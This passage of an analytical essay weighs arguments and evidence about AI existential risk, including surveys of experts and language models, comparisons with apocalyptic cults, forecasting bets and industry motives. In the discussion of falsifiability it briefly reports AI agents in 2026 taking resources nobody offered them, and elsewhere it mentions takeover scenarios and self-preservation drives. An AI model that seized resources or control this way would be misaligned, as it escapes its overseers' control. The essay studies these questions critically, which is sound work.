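Kauk warns against reading this as agreement among 241 new experts. Language models are trained on enormous quantities of human writing, including articles about AI risk and very probably the published results of this survey. Their developers then train them further to answer in acceptable ways. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. If a model was trained on text reporting expert estimates of 5% or 10% and then gives an estimate of 10%, it adds nothing to the experts' estimates.

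The models also resemble each other because they learn from much of the same text, so a large sample of them is less informative than its size suggests. By a standard formula, *n* sources whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent sources. The 241 models would be equivalent to about two independent sources with a correlation of 0.5, and to fewer than ten even with a correlation of 0.1, which seems far too low for systems trained on the same websites. The formula only measures how well averaging removes errors that differ between models, and an error common in the text they all learned from would remain in full.

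Two of the findings are harder to explain as simple repetition of published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's figure rose from 7.0% at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. More reasoning hardly changed the best guess but raised the top of the range. These findings may not mean that more capable models are better at recognizing danger, because price is a rough measure of ability and a more capable model may also be better at recalling what worried experts have written. Newer models are generally more capable too, but they did not give higher estimates than older ones, and they agreed with each other more closely. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

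He used one English prompt and one answer format, so the study doesn't show how firm the 10% is. Asking the same models for "1 in X" after a list of rare events such as lightning strikes would cost about another $35. If their answers fell sharply, as the public's did, that would be good evidence that the models had learned people's habits with numbers as well as their opinions about AI.

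## Comparison with apocalyptic movements

A person whose estimate changes with the wording of the question may have believed in the danger first and chosen a number afterwards. Some critics say the belief came from the old religious story of the end of the world, with AI in place of God or the Antichrist.

Apocalyptic belief, in the religious sense, is the expectation that the present world will soon end in a great upheaval, with punishment for the wicked and a perfect world for the faithful. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, distinguishes millennialism, the belief that a fundamental transformation of society is coming, from millenarianism, which usually means the more violent version in which a catastrophe comes before the utopia. Belief in a catastrophe with nothing good after it is therefore not, strictly speaking, millenarian.

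Dorothy Martin, a housewife who lived near Chicago, led a small apocalyptic group in the 1950s. According to Kelly's *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), she believed extraterrestrials had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would pick up her followers the day before. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had joined her, told some visiting teenagers that the aliens would save only 144,000 people, which he called "pretty select". Martin's group is a useful comparison because it had most of the features that critics see in the AI risk community.

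### Who makes the comparison

In a 2008 article, "Apocalyptic AI", the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared hopes for AI with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. Ancient believers who felt out of place in the world hoped that God would intervene, make a new world and resurrect them in perfect bodies. Geraci found the same hopes in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to upload their minds into machines and relied on evolution rather than God to bring this about. But Moravec and Kurzweil were enthusiasts, so Geraci's comparison fits people who long for superhuman AI better than people who fear it.

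The anthropologist Beth Singler attended a conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and followed discussions on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. She found hope at the conference and despair on LessWrong, and in both places people urged each other to act. Most LessWrong users are not religious (84% of those who answered a question about religion in 2016), but Singler argues that people without a faith can still inherit religious stories. She thinks these stories appeal to people as commentary on what they dislike about the present, but she doesn't infer from this that AI is safe.

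Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, group several movements under the name TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to radically enhanced humans, superhuman machines or life spread across space. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that the very distant future matters enormously. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres argues that powerful people in Silicon Valley share a secular end-times belief that digital beings will inevitably replace humans, and that many of these people welcome it.

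Torres groups Yudkowsky with Larry Page, the Google co-founder who calls digital life the desirable next step in evolution. The reason is that Yudkowsky said in an interview that he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. But Yudkowsky also said that people do not face this choice, and he opposes building such machines in the near future, so grouping him with Page hides the disagreement that matters most here.

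Torres, one of the best-known critics of AI apocalypticism, also thinks the danger is real and warns that AI companies may bring about human extinction. In the article, Torres calls these ideologies a threat as serious as nuclear war and says people should try to stop them as urgently as they would a killer asteroid.

Thelot treats the comparison as a reason for calm. In Thelot's account, most millenarian stories have six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds an equivalent for each in talk about AI and concludes that the warnings deserve less attention in policy and are more interesting as an expression of old anxieties. But the list combines the beliefs of people who disagree with each other. The prophecy that AI will free people from their bodies comes mainly from enthusiasts, while warnings about human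 survival come mainly from people who want the enthusiasts to stop.

### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

Concern about superhuman AI is fairly similar to apocalyptic movements in how soon disaster is feared. Hubinger and Irving both worry about the next ten years, but they give probabilities, whereas Martin gave a date. Their timing also depends on how quickly AI improves, so it can change as people learn more. Members of the AI risk community disagree about the timing by decades.

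The comparison is more complicated for paradise and damnation. Many people who fear AI also think that AI with the right goals could end disease and poverty, so they see the likely outcomes as either extremely good or extremely bad. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might torture everyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to create it. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein calls this "AI hell". Yudkowsky banned the topic and said that the post had caused psychological damage to some readers. Epstein also describes Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded for the worship of AI. Levandowski closed it in 2021, then relaunched it in 2023 and said that a couple of thousand people were joining him.

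These examples show how easily the subject attracts religious ideas, but the argument for catastrophe doesn't use them. Levandowski's church looks forward to a godlike AI, and Roko's idea is a thought experiment that the forum's founder suppressed. Carlsmith's six premises don't depend on any idea of paradise. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) similarly contrasts the millenarian expectation that society will become a permanent utopia with modern fears that technology will destroy society.

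Critics also see a chosen few in warnings about AI. Thelot notes that in these stories only a handful of technologists can save everyone, and Epstein calls Yudkowsky "a kind of prophetic hero" to several groups. Some people in the AI risk community do think they understand something that nearly everyone else has missed, but so did epidemiologists in January 2020, and some of them were right. In religious versions the chosen few also survive, whereas Soares expects to die along with everybody else. The closest match may be the technology executives whom the philosopher Carissa Véliz described to The Irish Times. She suspects that many of them feel safer than they are because they have fortunes and bunkers. But she was talking about people who make decisions about building AI, and most people who warn about it don't have bunkers.

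The AI risk community has no scripture. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is no standard argument to answer and "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They run an AI company and reject the warnings, so they have no reason to flatter the other side. They identify Yudkowsky as a central figure and think his book with Soares comes closest to a canonical statement, but many people who worry about AI risk reject its conclusion, and Carlsmith puts the risk far lower. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarises a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI that found the discussion fragmented.

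### The charge that nothing could disprove it

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made the critical comparison with religion most directly in September 2026. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she said in a CNN story that Scripps News republished.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Martin's prophecy clearly met that standard, because anyone in Chicago could see on 21 December that there was no flood. Some religious claims therefore pass Khlaaf's test, so it doesn't separate science from religion as clearly as she suggests.

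The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares can also be proved wrong. If somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods and people are alive and well fifty years later, the claim was false. The main problem with this test is that people would learn the answer only after taking the risk.

Khlaaf's objection works better against one step in the argument, Soares's claim that a self-improving AI would find methods no human has imagined. Showing that any given method would fail can't count against this claim, so people could keep believing it despite a great deal of contrary evidence.

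Other steps in the argument can be tested. If instrumental convergence is right, AI agents should sometimes take resources that nobody offered them, and in 2026 some did. A sceptic can point to the agents that gave up their own runs. Both observations bear on the argument, and either could have come out differently. Several worried participants in the eight-week collaboration with sceptics also lowered their estimates, which people immune to evidence wouldn't do. However, half of those who did were responding to politics and public opinion rather than to anything about AI systems.

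Lack of evidence is a separate and more damaging complaint. Barnett and colleagues expected *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence for its title, and say it isn't. The review of 81 papers found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". A reader who commented on Barnett and colleagues replied that it is unreasonable to accept only one kind of evidence, and that Yudkowsky had anticipated the demand. The reader has a point, because we can have good reasons to expect a nuclear war to be terrible without starting one. But physicists had tested nuclear bombs, and nobody has built a superhuman AI. Reasoning about an untested machine is much easier to get wrong, so people who rely on it should be less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares are.

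### Whether the likeness makes the belief false

Judging a belief by its origins would be the genetic fallacy. A better argument is that claims with the features of apocalyptic movements have nearly always been false, so this one is probably false too. The strength of that argument depends on which features are associated with falsehood, and other warnings share some of them.

| | Martin's flood | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
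|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A fixed day | Any day | Already under way | Years to decades, no fixed day |
| Paradise | For those the aliens rescue | No | No | Some hope for one if people avoid the catastrophe |
| Who escapes | 144,000 people | Probably some people | Most people, with great harm to many | Nobody, if it means extinction |
| Basis | Messages from aliens | Known weapons and known effects | Measurements and tested models | Argument, some experiments, some incidents |

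Nuclear war and climate change share the urgency and enormous stakes of Martin's flood, but both dangers are real. Martin based the flood prediction on alien messages. Climate scientists have earned trust because their models predicted warming that then occurred, mostly by about the expected amount. The case for AI catastrophe has a much better basis than Martin's prediction but a much weaker one than climate science.

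Palladium gives the earlier warnings less weight. It lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as disasters that people expected to destroy civilisation, and argues that the appetite for such predictions far exceeds the number that come true, since civilisation is still standing. Some of the predictions did fail, including forecasts of worldwide famine. But nuclear war can be a real danger even if it hasn't happened yet. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be about 46%. Palladium accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

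Its history is also hard to reconcile with Thelot's explanation. If ancient anxieties produce these fears whenever the world changes quickly, they should have appeared during the Industrial Revolution. Palladium finds no such fears in the 1770s, and in the 1860s only a worry about coal running out, largely confined to intellectuals. A defender of Thelot could answer that people then still expressed the same anxiety through religious prophecies. That may be true, but the theory would then fit both the presence and the absence of fear about technology, a flaw that critics of concern about AI usually attribute to the people who hold it.

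Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of apocalyptic events, and all that have come due have failed. For predictions of human extinction, however, survivors would see the same record whatever the danger. Suppose somebody on each of a hundred planets predicts extinction in a certain year, and the prediction comes true on thirty of them. Historians on the other seventy will report that every prediction of extinction in their history was wrong. If it had come true on none, historians on all hundred would report the same thing, so they can't infer from the failed predictions whether thirty planets were lost or none.

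This excuse applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. Martin's flood and the return of Christ would have left many. So would a permanent loss of human control to AI, which many worried researchers consider more likely than extinction.

The list also shows that people often predict the end of the world with complete conviction and are wrong. Conviction is therefore almost no evidence that a prediction is true, and this applies to Coxon and Hubinger, however sincerely they believe what they say.

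People who worry about AI can cite historical comparisons of their own. In 1942 a physicist who warned of bombs that could destroy a city would have sounded mad, and in 1519 the Aztecs had good reason to doubt that a few hundred strangers could bring down their empire. These examples show that strange predictions sometimes come true, but people select them afterwards and forget the strange warnings from the same years that came to nothing. The comparison should also include failed promises about AI. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1981, spent about $850 million on it, and ended it in 1992 without the thinking machines it had hoped for. All this is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but the resemblance to a religion adds very little for someone who has worked through the argument step by step.

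### What happened when predictions came due

*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists several of Yudkowsky's early forecasts that were wrong or overconfident. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that powerful nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules) would probably arrive suddenly, by 2010, and cause human extinction by default. Garfinkel explains that this belief was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute set out to build superintelligent AI, which Yudkowsky thought was the only way to control the nanotechnology in time. He also thought his team could build artificial general intelligence before 2010.

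This is the best evidence for the religious comparison. The end of the world stayed close while its cause changed, and AI went from saviour to destroyer. In Yudkowsky's defence, he was very young, and he asks readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He also gave up his institute's original purpose when he decided that it was dangerous. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* he would either drop his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. The failed forecasts are still a good reason not to take Yudkowsky's near-certainty on trust, but they have little bearing on the credibility of Hinton or Bengio, who didn't make them.

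A later forecast went better. In 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who has since warned of an irreversible loss of control, staked their reputations, but no money, on when AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* puts his own probability of this happening by 2025 at less than 8% and Yudkowsky's at more than 16%.

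Even Yudkowsky and Christiano, both careful people, had trouble wording their bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad. According to a note quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano first put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 at under 4%, before he looked at actual problems and the scores needed for a medal. He later said that the bet should depend on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's account that the test had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have won the bet.

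Yudkowsky's win is modest evidence for his view of AI progress. He thought gold was about twice as likely as Christiano did, so a reader who started out trusting them equally should now give Yudkowsky's view about a 67% chance of being the better one. Had no AI won gold, the same reader would have moved only to about 52% in Christiano's favour, because both men thought gold was unlikely. Yudkowsky also did better than the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament, who had thought gold less likely. But the bet was about how fast AI would improve, and both men already believed that AI might be catastrophic.

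Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves and may end up in control. He and his co-authors later graded their forecasts for 2025 and published the results, which showed that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. Apocalyptic prophets rarely check their predictions this way. However, people can be generous when they grade their own work, and the early forecasts were mostly about how capable AI would become. The scenarios become less exact as they approach an AI takeover. According to CNN, even Larsen's most optimistic scenario, in which the world agrees on how to develop AI, ends with machines taking over "at some vague juncture".

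### "When Prophecy Fails" and the evidence against it

Many people expect believers to cling harder to a prophecy after it fails. The idea owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined Martin's group under false pretences and waited with its members for the flying saucers. In their account, the group showed little interest in recruiting until the flood failed to come, then became more convinced than ever and eagerly sought publicity. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. People can relieve it by explaining the facts away, and winning converts makes the explanation easier to believe.

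Kelly argues that the book misreports what happened. He used Festinger's papers, which, according to the history site Bunk, became available in early 2025. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before December. They published letters in a magazine and planned a book, and Martin said aliens had ordered her to spread the news. Afterwards she recanted and the group broke up.

The psychologists also helped to produce what they described. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers didn't come, he mocked her first explanation and walked out of the house. He then returned, apparently ecstatic, and announced that all his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began writing a new message, which said that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. That message became the book's main example of believers rescuing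 their faith, and Kelly thinks it would not have existed without Riecken. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* adds that the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

Later studies mostly contradict Festinger as well. Kelly cites research on an American Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions reduced recruiting or weakened belief, or at least increased neither. He also re-examined five groups that an influential 1985 review had presented as survivors of failed prophecy. Two had collapsed immediately, a third had lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. Scholars overestimate how often such groups survive because the ones that disappear are hard to study, and the same distortion affects the record of extinction predictions.

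Kelly's critics think he goes too far. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that the book's flaws do little damage to the theory of cognitive dissonance, and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in UFOs. Martin's recantation was also incomplete. She suggested that the promised ascent might have been a spiritual one, and she spent a long career relaying messages from Jesus and extraterrestrials as Sister Thedra. Her larger view of the world seems to have outlasted the specific prophecy, just as Yudkowsky's outlasted his nanotechnology forecast.

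Festinger's book has influenced the AI risk community too. LessWrong readers discussing *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* noticed that Yudkowsky had relied on Festinger's book in an essay about why groups grow more extreme as their doubters leave. One of them pointed out that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail, bent the evidence to fit and then campaigned successfully to spread their theory, much as they had said the cult did.

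The AI risk community could one day be in Martin's position. Larsen says superintelligence is going to happen "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it". If governments do take steps and no catastrophe follows, he will be able to say the warnings worked, much as Martin said her group's light had held back the flood. He might well be right. The scientists who warned that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer say the treaty banning those gases worked, and measurements of the atmosphere support their claim. Larsen would need similar evidence, such as tests showing that AI systems try to seize control when built without the new precautions but not when built with them. That evidence would be more convincing if he and his colleagues described the tests before anyone knew the results.

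## Selection, motive and interest on both sides

Larsen forecasts AI for a living, and many others who warn about it are paid to work on the danger. Critics suspect that these people believe what they do because of their jobs. But a group can become alarmed in several ways, and each should leave different evidence.

### Four ways to end up in agreement

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants or needs to hold. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in her 1990 paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people can't believe whatever they like, so they search for a case that would look reasonable to an impartial observer. In one of her earlier experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was bad for women's health. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, but the amount made no such difference among men, which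 shows that having something at stake mattered.

| Process | What happens | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Worried people join the group | Members were just as worried before they joined |
| Deference | Members adopt the views of people they trust | Estimates cluster, and they move when a leading member's estimate moves |
| Motivated reasoning | Members go easy on evidence for the conclusion they want | People with more at stake are harder to persuade of the opposite |
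| Self-interest | People say what benefits them, whatever they believe | Private statements differ from public ones |

Selection alone can produce a very alarmed profession, even if no one makes a bad argument. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 AI researchers, 2,000 put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and 8,000 put it at 1%. If one in twenty of the worried researchers and one in a thousand of the rest go into safety work, the safety field will have 100 worried members and 8 calm ones. Its median estimate will be 30%, although the median for all researchers is 1%. The worried researchers may still be right, but the safety field's median would be 30% either way, so an outsider can't use it to judge whether they are.

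### What safety specialists answer

In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, including his own colleagues and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". One asked about this happening because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the other because of AI systems not doing what "the people deploying them wanted/intended". He got 44 replies.

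The second poll surveyed attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026, the organisers asked them: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

| Survey | Replies | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
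| May 2021 | 44 | Much worse future, from too little safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| May 2021 | 44 | Much worse future, from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 34% |

None of these is a probability of extinction from AI. In the 2021 survey, a wonderful future might count as a loss if it could have been far better, and one respondent complained that the survey left this unclear. The 2026 question doesn't mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics. One person at the summit put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but wasn't sure disempowerment would be bad.

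The specialists are still more worried than AI researchers in general. Nobody in the published summit results gave an estimate below 5%, whereas a quarter of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 1% or less.

They also disagree with each other, partly according to where they work. On the second question in 2021, respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a mean of 80%, compared with about 21% at OpenAI. Only five people named the institute as their employer, so the exact figures mean little. But the same arguments were available to everyone, so a fourfold gap between two workplaces suggests that the estimates are affected by whom each one hires, or whom its staff listen to.

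Another survey from about the same time went to a wider range of organisations and drew 75 replies. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, even though this question also covered deliberate misuse. Fewer of its respondents came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Respondents also chose from a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. The median estimate among AI safety experts can therefore be 10% or 30%, depending on which experts are asked and how.

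The 2021 survey's author had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to an outcome close to the one in his first question. Of the 19 people in roughly that group who replied, 11 (58%) did. If an insider can overestimate his colleagues' alarm by that much, a newcomer may defer to a consensus that doesn't exist.

One AI safety researcher made a similar complaint about the summit, objecting that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, recommended essays by the people most central to those ideas, polled the guests, and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that they soon began ranking the essays by guests' votes, and that many guests had probably answered the survey before reading them. The objection about invitations is harder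 to answer. Fifty-nine people who read the same authors and know each other provide fewer than 59 independent opinions, for much the same reason that Kauk's 241 language models provide fewer than 241.

Respondents to the summit survey leaned slightly towards spending less of the community's resources on the danger of misaligned AI taking over. They wanted much more spent on the danger of people using AI to seize power, with 43 of the 59 choosing an increase. These answers count against the view that respondents simply promote their own line of work. The recommended essays had argued for these priorities too, so the answers may again reflect deference, but not to a claim that the respondents' best-known worry needed more money.

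### Field's survey

If safety specialists are worried because they know more, other people who learn what they know should become worried too. Field looked for a link between such knowledge and worry among 111 people with graduate training or experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS conference authors, and about 10% took part.

He asked how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence and "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), and how much they agreed with nine statements. The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

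Many participants hadn't come across the basic vocabulary of the argument. The paper's summary wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it. Not knowing the term also doesn't mean rejecting the idea, since 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation.

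Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That's possible, but the correlation between unfamiliarity and scepticism fits the opposite explanation equally well. People already worried about AI have a reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while people who find the idea silly stop reading. Having friends in the AI risk community could also make people both more worried and better read, without either causing the other.

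The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the "overstated" claim is also weak, at 0.23. Familiarity therefore accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared).

Much of even this correlation could come from a small group. About 9% of the participants were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship programme that funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 on the "overstated" statement, while everybody else averaged about 3.3, a gap of about 1.45 standard deviations. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is my guess at a typical gap, not Field's figure. Even if familiarity made no difference among the other 91%, the whole sample would show a correlation of about 0.09 × 0.91 × 1.45 × 1.5 ≈ 0.18.

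Several kinds of data would help to show whether knowledge causes worry:

- Researchers could question students before they first meet these ideas and again a few years later. If people learn because they are worried, those who go on to read the most should already be more worried at the start.
- They could study people who learned the material for some unrelated reason, such as a compulsory course.
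- They could assign the reading at random.

Field tried the last of these. Participants read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings didn't clearly raise it more than the article did. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor test of what years of study would do.

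Newcomers at the Harvard event became more worried after an hour of argument, though that audience's estimates were already very high and the study had no control group. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew the arguments well by the end and remained unconvinced, so unfamiliarity with them can't fully explain scepticism.

### Mission, status, money and friends

The critics' best argument is that people who worry about AI risk may be sincere but biased. A clever student, for example, might read about the subject online and find people who take her seriously. She wins a fellowship, then gets a job funded by one of a few foundations that care about AI risk. Her friends, her colleagues and perhaps her partner share the belief, which gives her a part in what she sees as the most important event in history. If she came to doubt it, she could lose her income, her friends and her sense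 of purpose. She would have strong reasons not to examine the arguments for danger too closely, and she wouldn't notice that she was being lenient.

Some of this is well supported, including the sense of mission. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told WIRED he had heard colleagues at Anthropic talk about the "endgame" and "crunch time for humanity". He said they believed that Anthropic and its competitors would decide humanity's fate within a year or two.

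Social circles and funding also overlap. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament were far more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup, and Open Philanthropy funded both Carlsmith's report and the eight-week collaboration with sceptics.

But funding doesn't seem to have determined the estimates. Carlsmith's first estimate was well below what many people in the field believed, and he later published the superforecasters' much lower estimates, which his employer had paid for. People at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than funding, which should make it easier for researchers to express unwelcome views without losing their jobs. Ample funding could still create a selection effect by attracting people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

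The claims about status and the penalties for dissent are closer to conjecture. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks AI researchers for treating their probabilities as status symbols, with a "50+ guy" who gets credit for boldness. This may well happen, but the description isn't evidence that anyone raised an estimate to impress friends. Researchers could test these claims by comparing what people tell their colleagues with what they say anonymously, and by tracking what happened to the careers of people who became less worried.

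There is also some pressure to understate the risk. In the discussion of the 2021 survey, one researcher recalled unintentionally giving uncharacteristically low probabilities of rapid AI progress to people who might be put off by high ones. The researcher had also felt uneasy about answering honestly, even in a survey that was probably anonymous, for fear of making the community look strange. A person surrounded by worried friends may exaggerate the danger to them and understate it to everyone else.

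The critics also assume that people in the field want the danger to be real. In some ways they do, since it makes their work matter. But they also want to be wrong, because they expect to die along with their children if they're right. Kunda's theory doesn't predict which wish will affect their beliefs more.

For people who build AI, the most convenient belief is that the danger is serious, that somebody will build the technology anyway, and that their own company will be more careful. An Anthropic employee who thought the risk was zero would have no special reason to work there, and one who thought it was 90% would find it hard to justify staying. Coxon attributes roughly this view to Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), for *Scoop*, that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people to justify pressing ahead. If motivated reasoning is at work inside the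 companies, the belief that "it has to be us" is the first to examine.

### The marketing charge

Many critics think AI companies promote fear of extinction because a machine that could end the human race sounds extraordinarily capable, which attracts investors. Philip Ball writes in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everybody else. Richard Seymour develops the charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), using the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

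David Sacks, a venture capitalist, points to a different commercial motive. He argues that strict rules would protect the companies already at the top because new competitors would struggle to comply, according to Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*. Facebook once asked for regulation too, which looked to Newcomer like an attempt to pass its problems on to legislators.

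Coxon's resignation is strong evidence, at least in his case, against the simplest version of the charge, which is that the people giving these warnings don't believe them. He announced it on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of what he wrote. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares. Mills notes that the researchers who resigned over safety before him had worked for years and had presumably received their stock.

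His motives weren't perfectly pure, because he still owned shares in OpenAI and stood to gain if the public came to see its technology as enormously powerful. In November he called those shares "blood money" at an event at Stanford, but said he was keeping them because "I like money, bro". A few days later, after widespread ridicule, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported. But if he had wanted to get rich from AI hype, he could easily have done so by staying at Anthropic for another two months.

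His testimony is also limited. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but worried about what competition would lead it to do later. So he reports what his colleagues believe, and hasn't revealed any hidden danger. Marcus thinks he exaggerates how soon AI could do such things, but finds his account of the two companies plausible and disturbing.

Several colleagues supported him publicly within a day or so. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, admitted that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Others appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that the fear was common among her peers. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, said he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo reasonably asks whether he would do so once the company sold shares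 to the public, since making such a promise is much easier than resigning.

If people were exaggerating the risk out of self-interest, they would also be calmer in private than in public. Coxon says executives and senior researchers instead tone down their fears for the press. This is one man's account of conversations nobody else can check, but Wang's post and a similar one by Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, make it more believable.

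There's little sign of a planned campaign either. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) attributes the huge reaction to public unease that already existed after the Hugging Face break-in and other events that year. Lambert thinks Coxon had no idea the reaction was coming.

Employees had also published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. It is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, because companies endorsed it too, and signing something your employer supports is fairly safe. The endorsements are hard to interpret, since an agreed pace would suit a company that fears the technology but would fall behind if it slowed down alone, as well as a company that is ahead and wants to stay there.

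Seymour makes a better version of the marketing charge, which the points above do not refute. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but argues that their fear is still useful to the companies because it supports the argument that responsible people must build AI before irresponsible ones do. Economists call a similar alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were sincere or whether alcohol was harmful.

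It is hard to tell how much AI companies gain from warnings about extinction. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026, in what The Standard called the biggest share offering ever, two months after its own staff had warned that AI could kill everyone. The warnings clearly didn't ruin the offering, but they may not have helped it either, since investors could already see how much people were willing to pay for Anthropic's products. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes a similar but simpler explanation for the whole period, in which ChatGPT attracted money to AI and the rapid development that followed made people more worried about the danger. Investment and fear would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

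Sacks's explanation also fits some warnings better than others. A costly licensing system might protect Anthropic from smaller rivals. But Coxon has suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he says Anthropic should refuse to let AI build its own successors. It's hard to see how a company would profit from being barred from improving its product.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

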